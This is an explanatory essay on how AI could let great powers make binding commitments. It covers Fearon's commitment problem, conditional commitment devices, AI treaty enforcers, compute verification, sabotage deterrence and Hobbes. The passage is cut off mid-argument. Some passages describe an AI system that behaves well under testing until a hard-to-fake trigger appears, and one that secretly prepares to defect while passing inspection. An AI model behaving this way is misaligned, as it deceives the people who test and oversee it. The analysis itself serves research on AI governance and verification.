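# Binding commitments by a dominant AI power and by near-equal rivals

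## What it means to be bound, and what counts as dominance

A binding commitment is a pledge that its maker cannot later cancel alone, or could cancel only with consequences it would not accept. States have always found such pledges hard to make because no court or police force has power over them. Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task, could change that, for instance by letting two governments build machines that enforce a treaty even if either government wanted to break it. Others expect AGI to give one state or company so much power that it would have little reason to promise anything to anyone. Which of these happens affects how much people could still change later.

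A country might be six months ahead of its rival in AI, with neither side knowing whether the lead will last. It could promise the rival half of all the resources that AI eventually opens up, including those in space, if the rival agrees not to sabotage its data centres. Forethought's essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses a resource-sharing deal of this kind between the United States and China. It also notes that once one side is confident it could take most of the resources, it has a strong selfish reason to defect. Sanctions and concern for their reputation help hold states to ordinary agreements, but neither would deter a power that nobody could punish, so something else would have to hold the leader to its promise.

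### Commitment, credibility and release

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something. It is credible if adversaries believe that the country will keep it. Game theorists add a stricter condition, that keeping the pledge must be the rational choice when it falls due, though in practice people may believe a promise that fails this test. Because credibility depends on what others expect, it differs from bindingness, which depends on the promiser's options and what it would lose by breaking the pledge. A leader with a long record of honesty can be credible without being bound, and a device that binds a leader does not reassure others if it is secret.

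Whether a commitment binds a country depends on how much the country would gain by breaking it, *V*, compared with how much it would lose as a result, *m*. In one of Patell and Guest's formal models, even an aggressive state keeps its promise as long as *V* is no larger than *m*. For the country in the example, *V* is the other half of the future, so an embargo that looks ruinous today may be a small loss by comparison.

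Most commitments can be cancelled, and it matters who can cancel them. Release is the power to cancel a commitment, in law or in practice. The recipient of a promise usually holds it, just as only a lender can forgive a debt. A vow that a government makes only to itself is weak, since the same government can repeal it. In the example, the rival holds the release. But if the leader became overwhelmingly strong, the helpless rival would probably sign any waiver the leader wanted, so a shift in power can transfer the release to the leader without any change to the treaty. If the two countries had handed enforcement to an AI system built to ignore them both, perhaps nobody would hold the release.

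Threats are commitments too, but a country that threatens retaliation has to act only if the threat fails to deter, whereas a country that promises a rival half its winnings has to hand them over after the promise has worked, when the rival has already held back and has nothing more to offer. Machines have so far been more useful for threats. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. There is no such precedent for a machine that makes a superpower hand over half its wealth.

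The need to commit is also distinct from the ability to do so. A country needs to make a commitment when another party's choice today depends on what it expects the country to do later. The country with a six-month lead needs to make one now, because its rival can still attack the data centres. A few years later, when the rival is helpless, the leader no longer has that need, although it may have far better technical means of binding itself. Rivals of similar strength may have strong reasons to want a binding promise but no means of making one.

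### Degrees of dominance

The mildest form of superiority is a lead, which means having better models or more computing power than the next competitor. People measure it in months or in chips. A hegemon has much more than a lead. It has the strongest economy and armed forces and sets many of the rules, but other states can still refuse it on matters they would fight for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two things AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence as well and put rivals at the monopolist's mercy.

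A strategic monopoly is close to what most writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and notes that this depends on the competition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Patell and Guest define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Duration matters a lot for promises, because a power that expects its rivals to catch up in five years still has reason to care what they think of it. A dominant power is a state, company or coalition whose advantage is decisive in this lasting sense.

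Bostrom's other word, singleton, describes a world with a single highest decision-making body, rather than the strength of one power. Conquest or a treaty could bring one about. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises a less deliberate route, in which the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government if AI research speeds itself up enough (an "intelligence explosion").

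### Whether a decisive advantage is attainable

Some people think a six-month lead in AI might be enough for dominance, because AI systems help to build their successors, so better systems bring faster improvement. Suppose two countries follow the same curve six months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, a six-month lead amounts to six doublings, a factor of 64. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the best-known statement of this view, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes the same forecast for countries and alliances, and concludes that one country or coalition will probably end up far more powerful than all the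 others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less convinced. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they argue that very advanced AI might well give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but that the rivals would by then have systems only slightly worse than the leader's. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a related point: reaching a given threshold a week early does not confer supremacy, because what counts is the gap in capability. The two camps agree on that, but disagree about whether a small gap in time remains a small gap in capability. The arithmetic above shows why the answer depends on how fast progress becomes. Rendall and colleagues report the objection that espionage might close the gap anyway. A state that builds AGI also still has to turn it into wealth and power, and CNAS (2026), a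 Washington think tank, notes that this would not happen automatically.

Even a state with a wide lead in AI would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents to dominate them. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House volume published by the RAND Corporation. To undo deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried caches at the same time. It depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, cut its command systems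 off from outside networks, or put its missile submarines in a lake such as Baikal, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

Missile defence looks no easier, and bombs need not arrive by missile. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon asks why small nuclear devices could not travel the same way. His recurring example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Yet thousands of extra warheads have not made the United States any more able to invade and depose the regime. If so, an AI-driven economic boom would not give it that ability either.

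Patell and Guest report a similar conclusion from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. A decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which means meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. Coates thinks that even an actor with sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to meet them. By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation, which no state has been able to do since the late 1950s.

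Fearon's argument seems strong against a sudden, confident first strike, but it covers only large seizures of territory from states with well-protected nuclear forces, and most states have no nuclear forces. It also leaves out AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Fearon says only that nuclear weapons might then not be among the top five problems. Near-equal rivals are powers none of which could defeat the others without unacceptable losses, and by that standard the United States and North Korea are near-equals. If Fearon is right within those limits, a country could pull very far ahead in AI and still have near-equal rivals to whom its promises matter.

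In late 2026 nobody holds a decisive advantage. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the lead. In written testimony to the US House select committee on China, the analyst Kyle Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. Avi Parrack of Forethought argued in October that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, rather than the few months' lead in models.

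### Two definitions of lock-in

Commitments restrict particular parties. Lock-in describes what happens to the range of possible futures, whether or not anybody promised anything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, call an important feature of humanity's long-term future locked in at a certain time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
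- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are those that a hypothetical observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things such as the weather as random. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event under this definition. Independent groups scattering into space would also count if this made global coordination permanently infeasible, even if none of the groups intended that result.

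The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), which Finnveden and colleagues quote, it occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition depends on what people are able to do, which is hard to pin down. If a ruler who will live for ten thousand years could free everyone tomorrow but has no wish to, the future is not locked in by Ord's definition, because a single order would change it. It is also unclear whether an AI system whose designers gave it a strong dislike of certain reforms has the option of carrying them out. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the puzzle by looking only at what will probably happen. If the reforms are almost certain never to come, the matter is locked in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adopts their definition for much the same reason, and treats rulers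 who could change course but won't as among the central cases the concept should cover.

The inventors of the probabilistic definition admit that it doesn't distinguish a society that someone has rashly locked into a first guess from one that has reflected for a very long time and probably won't change its mind, though it remains willing to.

That difference matters a great deal to people who value humanity's survival partly because survivors can correct mistakes. If a first plan for the long-term future has an even chance of being good or worthless, a civilisation that can never revise it gets a good future half the time. If later generations would notice and repair half of the bad plans, the figure rises to three quarters. Such people work to prevent extinction partly to preserve that extra quarter, and a lock-in event can eliminate it while leaving everyone alive and rich. The loss may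 also go unnoticed. Forethought observes that moral progress often depends on open debate, and a world dictator need never hear an opposing argument.

Leaving everything open to revision is also dangerous, because a world could revise its way into tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues see some promise in institutions that can be changed only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution is like a binding pledge whose makers have thought hard about who should have the power to release them from it.

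### Four paths from a lead

The country with the six-month lead and its rival could end up in several arrangements. One is mutual commitment, in which the two sides make a deal while each can still hurt the other. Both give up some freedom of action, and both must consent to cancel the deal, unless they have built enforcement that neither can switch off.

Another is self-binding, in which the leader restricts its own future choices and asks for little or nothing in return, perhaps to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war. The leader may be able to undo a restriction it set up alone, so the restriction needs either an outside party strong enough to enforce it or a mechanism the leader cannot override.

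In an imposed settlement, the side that has won the contest sets rules for everyone else, such as a ban on rival AI programmes or a fixed allotment of territory in space, without being bound by them itself. The rules are as hard for the others to escape as any treaty, but the winner can change them at will.

Finally, a dominant power might rule without permanently binding anyone, including itself. It would decide each question as it came up and could reverse any decision later. Forethought allows that the range of possible futures could in principle remain wide even under a world dictatorship, because the dictator might one day reconsider or give up power. By Ord's definition, such a ruler need not lock in much, but by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, that depends on whether the ruler ever will reconsider. If the ruler predictably won't, the future is as settled as a treaty could make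 it.

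## Why near-equal rivals need commitments and how AI could enforce them

### Fearon's commitment problem

Two near-equal rivals should both prefer a deal to a war, since neither could defeat the other without losing more than it gained. Yet states in roughly that position have fought many times. Fearon addressed this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote about AGI. Both sides lose lives and money by fighting, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war produced. An explanation of war between sensible governments therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching that agreement.

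Fearon models a dispute between two states as the division of a prize worth 1. Suppose each state has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would do each state damage worth 0.1. War is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. Fearon proves that such splits exist under very broad conditions. Governments may still fail to agree on one because each has secrets about its own strength and resolve and gains by bluffing. But even governments that know everything about each other can fail to make a deal if one of them would gain by breaking it later and no authority could stop it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

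He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated encounters don't solve the problem, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

States face the gunslingers' problem when attacking first greatly improves the odds. In the example above, suppose that whoever attacks first wins seven times out of ten. A surprise attack is now worth 0.6 to either side, so each needs at least 0.6 to accept peace, and a prize of 1 can't give both that much. Both would still be better off with an even split than with an even fight, but neither would stick to it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so large. Even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have held extreme views about striking first, they did not reason this way.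 He thinks such advantages mostly make war more likely by leaving fewer workable deals.

He thinks shifts in power over time are a more common cause. Suppose the prize is an income of 1 a year, and both states value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. Each state would have an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the rising state would win nine times out of ten. War costs the declining state 1. If it fights now, it can expect half the stream minus that cost, which is 4. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's income of 1. From next year, war would be worth nothing to the declining state (a tenth of 10, minus 1), so it would have to accept terms that give it nothing. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now, which is worth 4, than by waiting, which is worth at most 1. A permanent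 even split would be worth 5 to each state, which is better for both than fighting now, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep to that split once it is strong.

The result is a preventive war. The declining state attacks to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later, and it can do so without greed, misunderstanding or fear of invasion. In 1914, Germany's leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but in Fearon's view everyone could see that such a promise was unenforceable, so it was not worth proposing.

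A country with a six-month lead in AI is like the rising state in Fearon's argument, and its rival has to decide whether to attack the leader's data centres while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to this case and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. AI could make the problem worse than it was in 1914, because the rival's odds of winning a war might go from even to hopeless within a year or two instead of a generation.

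### Conditional commitments

The gunslingers' problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit their AI programmes, and each must decide in private whether to comply or cheat. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

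If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and only 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and nothing by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same goes for B. So both cheat and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied.

If A bound itself to comply no matter what, B would cheat and take 4, so A needs a commitment that applies only if B has made the same one. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else, and the lawyers know each other's types. If machines replace the lawyers, each country chooses a machine to run its AI programme, and the machines then decide whether to comply.

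| | B: conditional machine | B: always complies | B: always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: conditional machine** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A: always complies** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: always cheats** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The conditional machine complies only when it meets another conditional machine. If B has installed one, A gets 3 by installing one too, and less by doing anything else. A never loses by choosing it, as the other two columns show. Both countries can now get 3 without a court. The bad outcome is still possible, because if each expects the other to cheat regardless, neither gains by switching alone. The rivals therefore have to talk and settle on the same machine.

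A conditional commitment device has to respond to the other device's design rather than its action. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues therefore require every device to specify a definite action against every possible opposing device.

With that rule in place, they prove that in any two-player game with a finite number of moves, commitment devices can make stable any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent bent on hurting it. Stable means that neither player gains by changing its device alone. The devices are voluntary, since either player can make an ordinary move instead. In the proof, each device contains a joint plan and a fallback move. If the two plans match, the devices carry them out. Otherwise,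 each device makes its fallback move, which holds the opponent to the minimum it could secure, so neither player profits by submitting a different plan.

A plan can include a lottery that neither side can rig, which helps when the prize can't be divided. For example, two parents who both want custody of a child could agree that one wins if their numbers match and the other wins if they differ, and then each seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. Either parent can guarantee an even chance by picking at random.

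The theorem makes strong assumptions: the players know each other's payoffs, each device can identify the opposing device without error, and nobody can tamper with a device after choosing it. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open who would build them and what happens when they are only partly visible. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players who have secrets and can make their disclosures conditional as well as their actions. This extension addresses both the commitment problem and the bluffing in Fearon's account.

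It may be much harder for machines to identify each other reliably. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, thinks systems built with today's methods could be as opaque to each other as human brains are, whereas early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would read one another's source code. Even a far more capable inspector might fail to read them. Leskelä notes that people have many billions of neurons and still mostly fail to understand a worm that has 302. A system could also arrange something in the outside world that lets it defect later, and then pass inspection honestly.

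### An AI enforcer

An AI enforcer is a proposal for building something like the conditional machine. The philosopher William MacAskill described one in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his 2025 essay for Forethought. He begins with a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent, and it would proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
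2. It gives the AGI force. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, engineers could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from making disloyal robots, and to consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
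4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Giving the AGI control of the military and police would make the constitution hard to overthrow. Existing constitutions depend on soldiers, judges and officials, who have wishes of their own and eventually die. A president who wants to ignore the constitution needs people to carry out the orders, and can sometimes find them. If all the soldiers and police were machines built to refuse such orders, the president would have no one to carry them out.

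Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, but each would also have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs and robots obeyed the treaty. A few units that secretly answered to their own government could be enough to seize the enforcer's computers or protect a hidden AI project. MacAskill thinks this verification would be possible in principle if researchers became good enough at interpretability, which means working out from a system's weights what it is trying to do. He expects both sides would want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

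Finnveden and colleagues had earlier proposed such systems as a solution to Fearon's commitment problem. People who disagree about values but would accept a compromise could jointly design AI systems that have the compromise as their goal, and arm those systems to defend it. In the example of the rising state, the AI systems would hand over half the income every year from the second on, even if the rising state's government no longer wanted them to. The declining state would then have no reason to attack in the first year.

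For this to work, engineers have to be able to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which is the unsolved problem of alignment. The goal also has to stay the same over time. Error-correcting storage can preserve a file almost indefinitely, but an enforcer has to learn about new inventions and new ways of cheating. Finnveden and colleagues warn that this learning could shift its goals or change how it interprets the treaty's terms. For example, a treaty from the 2030s that bans "weapons" will eventually have to cover things its signers hadn't thought of.

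Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution put hard questions to fresh copies of the original system, brief each copy differently, and have the copies compare their answers. They also suggest having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and regularly returning most working systems to a tested state. But testers can't simulate every situation, so a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, though they can't rule out every source.

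Their argument is mainly about a single institution guarding its own values. Drift is more dangerous in a treaty between rivals, because a small change that happens to favour one side looks the same as sabotage by that side. The rivals would probably also disagree about whether the enforcer had drifted or had correctly applied the treaty to a new situation.

### What inspectors can check

Most work on verification concerns a simpler promise, to keep within agreed rules when training and running large AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared computing power as it says it did, and that it isn't using any more in secret. The report describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

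- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

Any of these could in principle verify compliance alone, so a country that wanted to cheat would have to evade all of them. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary devices, and Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers do substantially more work on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

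A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked which parts of such a system would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. They are fairly optimistic about chips already known to inspectors, since someone can always cut the power to a monitored building. New chips also look manageable, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Governments could halt production if tracking failed.

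Finding chips that somebody has already hidden is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

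Those figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving a rough upper bound of about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public does. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for any given capability, so a hidden site that is harmless today could be dangerous in a few years.

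Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether a country's armed forces obey a treaty. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, but the software that decides whose orders a drone follows may run on very few. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Inspectors might therefore be able to verify a treaty on large training runs long before they could verify the one MacAskill describes.

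Simple rules would help. Patell and Guest note that each side has an incentive to argue for treaty conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. A rule confining weapons to certain places would be harder to dispute than a ban on first strikes, because a machine would only have to determine its location, not judge whether an attack counts as a first strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests using AI inspectors, which could examine secret code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. They would protect secrets better than human inspectors could, but both sides would still need a way to verify that the AI inspector can be trusted.

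### Other ways to hold a deal together

Fin Moorhouse's 2026 Forethought essay on early agreements between great powers lists several alternatives. Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of them could keep a deal in force through an intelligence explosion, but he is more hopeful than not. He also thinks leaders might reject the most promising ones as too strange and untested.

The most familiar arrangement is for both powers to grow in proportion, with each ready to retaliate if the other grows too fast or grabs too much. Repetition can then replace the conditional machine. With the payoffs in the first table, a country that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. Complying is better as long as the country values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arsenals worked somewhat like this, with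 satellites and inspections to reveal cheating.

But retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. If one secret project could win a decisive strategic advantage, the cheat would get 4 in every round, and even a very patient power would prefer that to 3. The two powers would be back in the gunslingers' position. Moorhouse accepts that a country might find it fairly easy to gather the key technologies in secret. Leskelä notes that when the stakes are rising, even a player that plans to cheat has reason to be honest until they are high enough, so a long record of good behaviour would offer little reassurance.

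Another option is automated self-punishment, in which each country gives AI systems control of some of its own assets and the systems damage those assets if the country breaks the deal. Patell and Guest discuss a version called automatic degradation, where the assets could be AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. The punishment would not depend on anyone else to impose it, but a rival would still have to verify that the mechanism did what its owner claimed. The owner could also train new AI systems without the mechanism. Patell and Guest consider making the discovery of any such system a trigger for the punishment, but a country could avoid discovery by training one in a hidden data centre. False alarms are also a danger. Leskelä mentions that unusual weather has almost caused mistaken nuclear launches, and a country might hesitate to adopt a mechanism that could wreck its economy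 because of a misreading.

The rivals could jointly build a third force strong enough to punish either of them, instead of each punishing itself. AI systems bound to the terms of the deal would run the force. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers, partly because whoever captured such a force would win everything. Moorhouse suggests that AI could make capture less of a problem, because the two sides would design the force's motives together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. This would require solving the verification problem and trusting whoever supplies the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action by verification tools that can also enforce rules. With only two parties, however, the one that cheated could block its own punishment.

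Finally, the rivals could merge some of their functions until neither could easily manage alone. Moorhouse's precedent is the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. He also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that the great powers develop frontier AI jointly. A country can't secretly get ahead in a project it shares with its rival, unless it copies the results and continues elsewhere. Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 suggests that merging makes leaving difficult but not impossible. European integration also took decades, and the rivals in an AI race may have only a few years.

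### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also keep a balance without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states would disable any AI project that threatened to give a rival a strategic monopoly, and that knowing this would discourage states from pursuing such projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as using well-placed or extorted insiders to tamper with model weights or training data. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against other targets.

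This kind of threat is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A government whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, which is why the Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to help ensure retaliation. But a government that sees a rival nearing a strategic monopoly can still prevent it, so it has a reason to attack and needs no machine to bind it. Data centres are also difficult to protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

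To keep the balance stable, however, each side has to know which actions the other would punish, or it might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and agreeing not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear attack. They also mention off-switches that the rivals would control jointly. So although the balance could start without a treaty, it would come to depend on several agreements, each with its own verification problem.

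*Against racing to AGI* includes the objection that AI might improve surveillance and computer security so much that sabotage stopped working. Only missile strikes would then be left, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Sabotage also can't stop a project that nobody has found, and it doesn't remove the commitment problem, because the leading state still can't promise to use its future power gently. The rival repeatedly wages or threatens very small preventive wars in the hope of avoiding a large one. Hendrycks and his co-authors present the standoff as a way to gain time, during which states would have an incentive to develop better verification. They do not expect it to last for decades.

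### Incompatible threats

The ability to make binding commitments can also leave both rivals worse off, because they can use it to make threats. In another version of the custody dispute, Kalai and colleagues give 3 to a parent who insists while the other yields, 2 to the one who yields, and nothing to either if both insist. A parent who is visibly bound to insist will win, because the other would rather take 2 than nothing. Both parents therefore want to bind themselves first. If they do so at the same moment, or if one doesn't notice the other's commitment in time, both get nothing because neither can back down. Two great powers could end up in the same position if each built an automated force that would fight unless its side got 60 percent of a disputed territory. Leskelä thinks that binding promises may generally be easier to make than binding threats, because both parties to a treaty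 want to help verify it, while the target of a threat can refuse to look. The exception is simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but can't represent the terms of a complicated treaty.

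## The argument that a dominant power has no need to bind itself

Rivals of similar strength look for binding promises because each can still hurt the other. A power with a decisive strategic advantage has nothing like that to fear. If it wants a foreign data centre closed, it can close it, and if it wants territory in space, it can take it. That suggests a simple argument:

1. A power binds itself only to win cooperation that depends on its future conduct.
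2. A dominant power can get what it wants without such cooperation.
3. So a dominant power has no reason to bind itself.

Premise 1 fits Fearon's account of war, in which a rising state would like to bind itself so that its neighbour does not attack. Premise 2 looks almost true by definition, since a decisive advantage means being able to get one's way against everyone else. But a power that can defeat all its opponents may still need its own soldiers, officials and lenders.

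The conclusion is only that a dominant power has no motive to bind itself. Such a power could still be generous for as long as it liked, and it could still bind everyone else. A separate, more radical claim is that it could not bind itself even if it wanted to.

### Whoever can bind can release

In "Of Civil Laws", chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, is not bound by them. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles it, and Hobbes reasons that somebody who can be free at will is free already. He concludes that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

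In Hobbes's view, a custom has the force of law only because the sovereign has stayed silent about it, however long people have followed it. Similarly, a conqueror who leaves a country's old laws in place becomes their author, because they now remain in force by his authority. If Hobbes is right, a dominant power that had kept a promise for two hundred years would have shown only that it had not yet wanted to break it, and each new ruler would inherit the power to break it.

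Appointing a supervisor doesn't help either. Some English lawyers thought that only Parliament could control the common law. Hobbes replied that anyone else with the right to dissolve Parliament also has the right to control it, and is the real sovereign. A supervisor therefore can't restrain a ruler who can dismiss it, and if it can dismiss the ruler instead, it has become the ruler itself.

An AI enforcer answers part of Hobbes's argument, which assumes that the ruler keeps the power to repeal laws. A ruler could give up that power by handing every weapon to an AI army and police that refuse any order against a fixed constitution and ignore any repeal of it. The ruler could not reverse this decision, even after regretting it the next day.

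Hobbes would probably reply that the enforcer is now the sovereign. He warned that a crafty interpreter can give a law a meaning its maker never intended, "by which means the interpreter becomes the legislator". Nobody could overrule the enforcer's reading of the rules it enforces. If it had the last word on everything, the ruler would have abdicated. But an enforcer might uphold only one rule, such as a ban on attacking a certain neighbour. The ruler who made that rule could no longer change it, but would still be in charge of everything else. Hobbes's picture of a single undivided sovereign fits that arrangement badly.

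An enforcer can hold a dominant power to its word only if the ruler has kept no way to override or overpower it. An engineer might have left a secret override, or the ruler might still own chip factories that could equip a second army. The enforcer has to be stronger than the power that built it, at least on the matter it enforces. So a dominant power could bind itself, but only by giving up some of its dominance, and it would need a strong reason to do that.

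### Rulers who start strong

No power has ever had the kind of dominance that AGI might bring, but many dictators have been much stronger than anyone else in their countries. The political scientist Anne Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), asks why some of them accept limits on their power. She starts from Hobbes's problem, that a leader who can create an institution can also take it apart. She argues that rules restrain a dictator only if they give real power to somebody else.

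Tanzania and Guinea both began independence with a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. Under its founding president, Julius Nyerere, Tanzania added term limits and an order of succession to its constitution, and vice presidents stayed in office long enough for everyone to recognise them as likely successors. In Guinea, President Sékou Touré allowed no term limits or clear succession rules, and the average defence minister lasted less than three years. When Touré died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. When Meng wrote, the Tanzanian regime was still in power after four peaceful changes of leader.

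Meng's *Accessing the State* formally models the choice these leaders faced. Suppose a ruler and the country's other leading politicians have an income of 1 to divide this year and another 1 next year. If the politicians rebel this year, the fighting destroys a tenth of the income and the winner keeps the rest of both years' income. The politicians' chance of winning varies from year to year between 0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.4.

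A weak ruler might take office in a year when that chance is 0.8. Rebellion is then worth 1.44 to the politicians (0.8 times 1.8). The ruler can offer them all of this year's income, which is 1. But next year the ruler will probably be stronger and will pay only enough to prevent a revolt, which on average is 0.36 (0.4 times 0.9). The total is 1.36, which is less than 1.44, so they rebel. A promise to pay them more next year wouldn't help, because the ruler would have no reason to keep it.

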